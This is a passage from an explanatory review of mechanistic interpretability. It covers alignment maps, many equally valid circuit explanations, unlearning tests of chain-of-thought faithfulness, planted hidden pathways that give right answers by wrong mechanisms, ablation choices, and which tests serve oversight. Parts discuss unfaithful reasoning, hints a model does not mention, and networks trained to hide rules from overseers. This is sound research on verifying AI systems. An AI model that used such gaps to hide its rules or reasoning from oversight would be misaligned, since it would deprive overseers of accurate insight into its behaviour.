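- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, and some alignment map gives it an IIA of 100%.

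The assumptions suggest how such a map can exist. Since each input produces distinct activations, φ can identify the input from its activations, compute the value of the algorithm's variable for that input, and store the value in separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of φ has to turn the new coordinates back into activations. Each possible output has some activations that produce it, so the inverse can return activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the algorithm and needs little more from the network than a label for each input.

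The theorem does not apply to the small network above because the network violates the second assumption. Its first layer does not distinguish (0, 0, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 0, 0), so no map could make the rival algorithm fit. Real language models come closer to satisfying this assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding, and they cite evidence that trained models nearly do so.

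A theorem that certain maps exist does not show that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They compared linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, with non-linear maps built from small reversible networks. In a three-layer network trained on the matching task, linear maps had much lower IIA in the last layer than in earlier ones, which could suggest where the network stores its intermediate results. But with non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA even in a network with random weights.

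They then used the name-completion task that GPT-2 did well on and DistilGPT-2 failed. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on four Pythia language models (31 million to 410 million parameters) with random weights. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the maps could still align the algorithm to them after training, though less accurately. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes a network that solves the task.

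Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every point, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy.

This pattern suggests repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network as a control. The eight-layer map fails this control because it scores just as well on the untrained copy, so its perfect score is no evidence about what the model learned. The linear map's score does depend on training. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify concluding that the model stores the variable linearly, though they find that conclusion tempting. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy,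 so even these maps may learn part of the task themselves.

### Many perfect explanations of one network

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list possible explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. They counted the following:

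- 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly when run without the rest of the network.
- Each of these circuits had 536 consistent readings on average, where a reading assigns a logic gate such as AND or OR to every neuron. This makes about 45,500 explanations in total.
- The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 ways to do this with an IIA of 100%, and both algorithms had some.

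A neuron's activations can fit more than one description. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if values of 1 and above count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

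The counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a perfect circuit can include parts that contribute nothing. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little added noise, so the data constrain the explanations very weakly. Still, both XOR algorithms passed every swap in the same network, so the test failed to decide between them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because being one neuron larger is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

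They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. But if two explanations place a variable in different neurons, they can imply different edits, and the tests run so far may not show which edit will still work on new inputs.

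### Generalization as a further requirement

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Even a contrived map lets someone control the network, since every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. In their view, such a map is a true claim about implementation but usually a bad explanation.

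They argue that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in untested cases. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for pairs of arrows. The internal state that means "same" would then have to respond correctly to arrows too. A map that stores a separate entry for each known input gives no prediction for arrows. They expect maps to generalize when they use the network's own way of encoding information, which may be linear for many language models but need not be for every system.

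Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their perfect IIA scores came from new sentences that reused the names in the map's training data. When they tested the map on sentences with other names, IIA was low. Testing on held-out data of the same kind therefore missed a problem that a modest change in the inputs exposed.

On the matching task, Sutter and colleagues found that reversible networks learned the contrived maps well for all but one of the algorithms they tried. The exception, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50%. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that such maps are very hard to find and that reversible networks could not learn them, but this fits only the exception. Testers therefore can't rely on difficulty of training to rule out contrived maps, and need to check generalization directly.

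Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the abundance of explanations by defining two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers test whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works.

For each network, they make variants by altering parts outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear function converts one set into the other with less error. If p is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer, their score is

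congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the two networks work the same way, neither should be consistently closer, so p is about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. The transformers used six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between transformers that used the same method, averaged 0.43 between those that used different sorting methods, and averaged 0.01 between those that sorted and those that counted. Sun and Toneva also compared models on the name-completion task, for which earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families.

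The results for the 600 transformers are strong evidence because the right answers were known. The comparison of model families is weaker evidence because models in a family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever method they use. The test also requires a circuit before it can make variants, and it assumes that linear similarity is the kind that matters. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that if every possible alignment map is allowed, every network implements every explanation, which makes the comparison uninformative.

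### Unlearning a step of stated reasoning

Swapping activations requires an explanation whose parts correspond to parts of the network. A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, has no such parts. Researchers often test it by inserting a mistake into the text and checking whether the answer changes. But the answer may stay the same because the model uses correct information in its weights, or it may change even though the mistake has nothing to do with how the model would normally reach the answer.

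In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) intervene on the weights instead. Suppose a model reasons that whales are mammals, that mammals have lungs, and so that whales breathe air. The researchers train the model to make the content words in one sentence of this reasoning less likely. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's outputs on other reasoning steps. They change only one matrix in each feed-forward layer, where earlier work suggests that models store facts. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. They count a chain as faithful if at least one of its steps is.

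Across 16 combinations of four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, this test classed 22% to 71% of chains as faithful. Inserting mistakes changed the answer in 16% to 65% of cases, and this percentage was lower than the test's in 12 of the 16 combinations.

Tutek and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound. Even when the stated reasoning is faithful, an answer may stay the same because the unlearning failed or because the model has a second way to reach it. The lowest figure, 22%, came from the combination in which unlearning was weakest, reducing the probability of the target sentence by only 19%.

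However, some answers may change for unrelated reasons. Unlearning a step left 95% to 99.5% of answers to other questions in the same set unchanged, but a chain has about five steps. If each step had a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 14% of chains would be wrongly credited as faithful. Tutek and colleagues also found that answers changed more often when unlearning was stronger, with a correlation of 0.94. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful, but stronger unlearning could also just do more damage. A useful control would be to unlearn equally relevant sentences that the model did not write.

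Other evidence suggests the changes are often more than random damage. When the model's answer changed both with and without written reasoning, its new reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, according to another language model. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much unlearning that step reduced the answer's probability. This fits the earlier distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

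The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, because different answers probably have different causes. It therefore excludes the problems where a model most needs written reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the unlearning test to reasoning that had failed a hint test, in which researchers add a hint to a question and class the reasoning as unfaithful if the model adopts the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The paper argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because a model might use a fact that it states and also be swayed by a hint that it does not mention. Unlearning the fact would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the unlearning test, but a reader would still not know about the hint.

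## When an intervention gives the right answer for the wrong reason

An interchange intervention mixes the internal states of two runs of a network, and the result may be a state that no input would produce. The network could then reach the predicted answer through a part that it never normally uses. In that case, the answer could mislead researchers, who usually treat it as evidence about how the network works on ordinary inputs.

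### States that no input produces

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second neuron's value from the second run into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that enough swaps of single activations will leave the region that natural activations occupy, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produced activations that departed from natural ones.

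A departure from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If the next layer computes Wh from the activation h, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the network normally works.

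They give an example in which four activations feed three neurons:

p = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

q = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

r = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if p + q + r is above zero, and "B" otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. A common intervention for changing the answer from "B" to "A" adds the average A state minus the average B state, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

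| State (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | p | q | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

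The intervention works both times, but in the fifth row the answer comes entirely from r, which is zero in every natural state. In the last row, p has the same value as in a natural A state, but it is above zero only because h₄ is 0.5, and h₄ is 0 in both natural A states. A neuron can therefore have a normal value because of an abnormal combination of inputs.

A departure can also seem harmless in testing but cause an error later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", which it gives when a context signal is strong enough. In natural states the signal has to exceed 1.25, but after the intervention in the fifth row, 0.75 is enough. A tester who tried only signals weaker than 0.75 would miss the error.

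As a partial remedy, they trained alignment maps to produce states close to natural ones. On an artificial task, this reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering interchange intervention accuracy, and the maps worked better on new classes. They did not find a general way to distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

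Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one kind of hidden pathway. Their simplest example is a network that takes an input x, has three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

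We now run the network on x = 1 and replace the sum h₁ + h₂ with its value from a run on x = 5, leaving the difference h₁ − h₂ unchanged. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced the signal, although the third neuron has not changed.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the names. They searched in a layer of ordinary neurons that earlier research had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, which was the aim.

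| Activations swapped | Layer of ordinary neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output by itself. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that three important attention heads ignore hardly changed the effect.

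Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions in every layer of ordinary neurons between two communicating parts of a model. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output, which leaves plenty of room for such directions. They found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

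In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, agree that this geometry is common but deny that it is an illusion. They argue that the third neuron in the toy network, which both sides accept as the real carrier of the signal, fails the same test. When they remove its disconnected part, a swap from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

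This result depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Wu and colleagues use the vector that remains after the removal, which is shorter than the original, without rescaling it. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and with that length the output is 5 again. But the output is also 5 for the misleading direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction of its hidden layer. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. The GPT-2 layer has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

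Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The misleading direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream, so they regard the result as a failure to find any structure. They add that the model's preference for the right name can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. For example, a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the preference by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, and that three parts with this much influence could together reverse the answer.

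Swapping the whole layer had the opposite effect from swapping the direction, which is good evidence that the layer does not normally pass on the order of the names. This evidence is not conclusive, because the layer could contain two signals that cancel, though Makelov and colleagues find this implausible. However, interchange intervention accuracy was only 4.2%, so a tester who used that measure would not have been misled. To learn how often testers are misled, researchers need cases where they know which mechanism produced the answer.

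### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases in September 2026 by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway consists of 24 units of the form

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to one of the model's later layers and u is a direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the units are silent on all these prompts and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes u · x past b switches a unit on, which then pushes the model toward one of the answers.

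The two tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" and matching a verb to its subject. The experiment compared the answers with the pathways on and off for 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. An intervention counted as a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the intended answer only with the pathways on.

An obvious way to find these cases is to measure how far an altered state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states (local PCA). They evaluated each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

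On the gender task, both distances had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. At 0.21, the genuine success is farther from natural states in 79% of pairs. Liu and Chen suggest that some planted pathways flip the answer after a small change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the measure would not be reliable, because AUROCs on the verb task ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

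Their alternative examines what happens after the intervention. They record the range of each later neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, rerun the intervention with every neuron confined to its range, and compute

hidden-pathway contribution = (margin − margin with neurons confined) / typical margin on natural prompts

The margin is the model's preference for the answer it gives. If the margin falls from 5 to 1 and the typical margin is 4, the contribution is 1.

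This test reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed single neurons outside their natural range. Some of that success follows from the setup, because when the pathway consists of new units, their natural range is zero, and confining them to it turns the pathway off. Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success in almost the same way, and they treat these cases as a sanity check.

In a harder version, they spread the pathway over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual. On the three larger models, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70. Moving the later activations toward nearby natural ones before confining them raised the AUROC to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. But on the gender task it was only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen.

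### Searches that find the wrong mechanism

Training an intervention to succeed makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the more visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task got most of their margin from those pathways. On the verb task, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if the search could have found an easier way to succeed.

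In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activations in later layers cut the share of successes on the gender task that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the search was also barred from the directions that carry most of the real signal, between 92% and 100% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

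Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. Liu and Chen therefore also applied their test to the unmodified models and counted successes with a contribution above 1. With standard interventions, these were at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and Qwen had none.

They then stopped the search from using the direction it had found before or the largest direction of variation. None of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B had a contribution above 1, but in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task had contributions above 1. These 59 are only candidates for successes that used the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the natural mechanism, and later layers may respond to the confinement in ways that exaggerate the contribution.

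The low rates for standard interventions support Wu and colleagues, but only for pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their natural range, and at most 2.6% when they stayed inside it. The test also confines only ordinary neurons at the last position in the text, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or other positions.

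### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Even an intervention that uses the real mechanism can give a misleading measurement if the effect of one part depends on the state of another. Suppose part A feeds part B, their activations are a and b, and both are zero on the original input. When only A is changed, b takes the same value as a. Under one explanation, the output is b, and under a rival, it is b + a(b − a). Setting a to 2 makes b equal 2, so both explanations predict 2. Setting b to 3 while a stays at zero gives 3 under both. Changing either part alone therefore can't distinguish the explanations, but setting a to 2 and b to 3 together can, because the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5.

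Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much remains undetermined when a tester changes only one part at a time, for formulas with terms up to the third degree and parts with linear connections. With two parts, such a formula has 10 coefficients, and 3 independent combinations of them remain undetermined. With five parts, it has 56 coefficients, and 40 independent combinations remain undetermined. Changing several parts together may put the network in an unusual state, but without doing so the tester could not distinguish explanations that differ only in these combinations.

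The problem may be small in a real circuit. Kadu and colleagues held the output of a later attention head in GPT-2's name-completion circuit fixed, changed an earlier head, and measured how much the later head's effect changed. The median change was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. They consider this result exploratory.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied more of the same circuit and found that some components looked too important, or not important at all, because their importance depended on other components. They prove that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and are negligible where the model is nearly linear between the two. Both results can hold because one connection may be nearly linear while others are not.

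### Circuits in altered surroundings

When a tester ablates everything outside a circuit, the parts inside still compute normally, but they receive inputs they might never get in the full network.

Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes ReLU(x + s − 10), where s comes from outside the circuit and is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half. At x = 1, the neuron's true output is 0 or 2.

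- Zero ablation sets s to 0, so the neuron always outputs 0.
- Mean ablation sets s to 10, so it always outputs 1, which never happens in the full network at x = 1.
- Resampling takes s from another prompt. The output is then 0 or 2, but it is wrong for this prompt half the time.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this effect context distortion and test whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They ran four automatic circuit-finding methods on four tasks with published circuits: completing a name, choosing a later year, completing a Python docstring and forming an acronym. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP trains a mask over the connections.

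For each task and method, the experiment compared pairs of circuits of the same size. The standard score was a circuit's KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. A held-out test on 100 other prompts measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, for the year task, how often it chose a year later than the starting one. This test always used resampling. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the held-out test.

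| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Each percentage is the share of pairs that the KL score misranks when it uses that kind of ablation. The number in brackets is the average held-out loss, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in those pairs.

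With resampling, the loss was only one or two points on average. A single prompt out of 100 is worth one point, so some of these errors may be chance reorderings of nearly equal circuits. Larger errors did occur in a separate experiment on the same tasks, for which Geng and colleagues made their own circuits by editing published ones. There, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked with resampling had a gap of at least five points, as did 10,607 of the 16,234 misranked with zero ablation.

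They also tested whether context distortion causes the errors. They selected 100 pairs that the KL score misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a gap of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits and scored both circuits again. This corrected the ranking on both sets for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough.

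The restoration experiment shows that the surroundings affect which circuit scores higher. But a pair can be ranked only two ways, and the researchers tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair, so many rankings may just be easy to flip. Checking the result on new prompts does not rule this out. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking.

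### Choosing a kind of ablation

Zero ablation did worst for three of the four methods, and resampling did best for all four. But the comparison favors resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used it in the held-out test that determined which circuit was better. The results therefore do not show that resampling describes the network most accurately.

Ten small models with known mechanisms provide better evidence against zero ablation. In one of them, the known circuit gave the full model's answer 99.89% of the time under resampling. With zero ablation, the KL score misranked this circuit against 71.7% of the altered circuits, with an average gap of 61 points. With resampling, it misranked the circuit against 1.1% of them, and with mean ablation, against none. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues compared the published name-completion circuit with edited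 versions, with error rates of 3.9% and 33.9% respectively.

### What "worse" means for a circuit

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their standard for deciding which circuit is worse measures behavior and does not identify the mechanism. Suppose one circuit contains the whole mechanism but needs a supporting signal from outside the circuit, while another contains a rough shortcut that works without it. Resampling scrambles that signal, so the first circuit could reproduce fewer of the model's answers and count as worse, even though it describes the mechanism better. A misranked pair therefore shows that two measures of behavior disagree, but not which circuit is closer to the network's mechanism.

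The held-out test can be hard to interpret. The published docstring circuit gave the full model's answer only 34.0% of the time, while the circuits found by Edge-SP averaged 37.2%. The published circuit may be incomplete, or it may depend on signals that resampling destroys.

Some evidence supports the test. The known circuits in the ten small models gave the full model's answer 97% to 100% of the time, and replacing more of their connections generally lowered this figure. But more than one circuit can score high. In the largest of these tasks, EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of the same size that averaged 100.00%, slightly above the known circuit's 99.93%. Researchers can compare those 30 circuits directly with the known one, which they cannot do for an ordinary language model.

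## Which test should count for oversight

Every test described so far can pass a wrong explanation, and some can fail a right one. Which mistakes matter most to an overseer depends on what the explanation is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses, including watching a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its weights and predicting its behavior in new situations. Lenders in the United States have another use for explanations, because the law requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit.

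| Use | Claim the explanation must support | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behavior in new situations | On inputs of this kind, the network will do this | Outputs on new and altered inputs that played no part in building the explanation |
| Finding a hidden goal or rule | The network follows a rule that ordinary inputs rarely reveal | Whether the method finds rules that researchers planted; then inputs and interventions that should trigger the suspected rule |
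| Checking an update | The update changed this behavior and little else | Outputs before and after, and the content of the weight difference |
| Editing a model | Changing this part will change this behavior and little else | The planned edit itself, with a check for side effects |
| Giving legally required reasons | These factors led to this decision | Altered versions of the same case, chosen to suit the purpose of the law |

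Weight distance is not sufficient for any of these uses. It comes closest for updates, where the old and new weights have the same format, but preference training had a large effect on OLMo-2-1B while moving its weights by less than a thousandth of their length.

Hidden goals are the hardest case because the overseer doesn't know what to look for. Researchers can measure how well a method finds hidden rules only in networks whose rules they already know.

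### The case for judging by behavior

Some researchers think an unfaithful explanation is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about behavior. Their argument has three steps:

1. Overseers care about what a system does, such as the text it writes and the decisions it makes.
2. An internal difference that never changes an output, on any input, makes no difference to what they care about.
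3. An explanation is therefore good enough if it predicts the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes close to this view by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it.

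The argument is weaker for those other goals because developers edit and retrain networks, and two networks that agree on every input can respond differently to the same change. Networks A and B from the discussion of symmetries both output −1 for inputs of 5 and 1. If we halve the signal from the first neuron in each, A outputs −0.5 and B outputs 0. An account of B would correctly predict all of A's outputs but mislead someone who was about to edit A.

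A defender of behavioral agreement can reply that a good explanation should also predict outputs after edits, because the edited network has behavior too. This is sensible, but it is an argument for testing interventions. It also gives up the main practical advantage of comparing outputs, which is that nobody needs access to the network's internals.

Prediction also has limited value by itself. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, in their own test, anyone with access to the model could run the altered prompt instead of predicting the result. An explanation is more useful if it suggests an input that nobody had thought to run.

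### The case for matching the mechanism

This position starts from Olah's worry that a mechanism different from the network's own may match the network only on familiar data. Nobody can check all unfamiliar data in advance, so an overseer needs some reason to believe the mechanism is right before trusting the explanation on such data.

Olah distinguishes getting the mechanism wrong from a lack of simplicity. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, and an explanation describes them as seven separate features. The explanation may be clumsy, but people can still learn true things about the network from it. Olah considers a wrong mechanism more serious because it undermines the hope of explanations that people can deeply trust.

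Nobody can check the mechanism on every input either. Researchers compare slopes at sampled inputs and swap activations between sampled pairs, and their choice of ablation can change which of two circuits scores higher. Even careful work may not settle on one mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams who studied the same model on the same task and produced contradictory explanations that both seemed valid.

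A weaker version of Olah's position still holds despite this objection. Internal tests can't prove that a mechanism matches, but they can provide more evidence per input. In the toy model with a memorized point, comparing three outputs at that point found no errors, while comparing the nine slopes found six. An explanation that passes both kinds of test therefore deserves more trust than one that has only matched outputs, though how much more is unclear.

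However, internal agreement can't replace a comparison of outputs. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studied models judging ethical disputes, with and without a suggestion that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The researchers trained a module to edit a model's activations so that the model would behave as if the prompt had been different. The results suggest that closely reproducing the activations may not be enough to reproduce the behavior, and that training the module to match the model's output probabilities works better.

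### The case for starting from the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues object to replacement models for a different reason. A transcoder has a different architecture from the layer it replaces, and often more capacity, so it can perform computations that the layer cannot. To choose a suitable replacement, researchers need a fairly clear idea of the form of the network's computation, which is what they are trying to find out. Parameter decomposition does not require them to choose a replacement architecture, because any combination of components is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

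This has a particular advantage for checking updates because components are directions in weight space. One could describe a training step by the components it strengthened, weakened, changed or added. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They present both ideas as future work. If either succeeds, it would be much more useful to an overseer than the length of an update.

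But staying within the architecture does not guarantee that the parts are right. A lookup table can be split into weight components that add up exactly, and VPD's decomposition broke down under a strong search for harmful removals. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that their graphs show how strongly one component influences another but aren't enough to calculate the network's output. They add that their method looks for explanations that use few weights at a time, but a computation that uses few weights isn't necessarily simple.

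They would answer that their stricter rule about removing parts excludes the lookup table, and that harmful removals matter only if someone is likely to make them. They think the supposedly inactive parts do slightly affect the network's output, and that leaving them out makes the description much shorter while keeping it mostly faithful.

The reply is convincing for someone who can test a planned edit before using the model, but less so for someone looking for a hidden rule. A developer may have trained the network to hide the rule, or the rule may depend on a rare combination of parts. An overseer has little basis for judging which combinations are too unlikely to matter.

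### The case for letting the use decide

Shanklin and colleagues (November 2026) argue that the search for one correct test is a mistake. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate.
2. A feature ranking or a list of reasons does not determine its own claim, as the two readings of "superb" in the earlier review showed.
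3. The explanation's purpose has to determine the claim, so whoever chooses a test must justify it for that purpose.

They break each test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. The eight established tests they analyze, including infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, differ only in these choices.

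Their main example is refused credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell people the "principal reasons" for refusing them. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but lenders must still give reasons.

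Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind this duty. Lenders who must explain a refusal may be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their record or correct a mistake in it.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose which reasons to give an applicant when a machine learning model denies credit. The method starts from an approved reference profile, changes one factor at a time to the applicant's value, and records how much each change raises the predicted risk of default. It then averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of changes, a method known as baseline Shapley. The denial notice lists the factors with the largest averages.

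Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise the score by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. If the factors are added one at a time, the short history adds 4 points in the half of all possible orders where it comes after the heavy credit use and none in the rest, so its average contribution is 2.

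| Factor | Average contribution | Drop in score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
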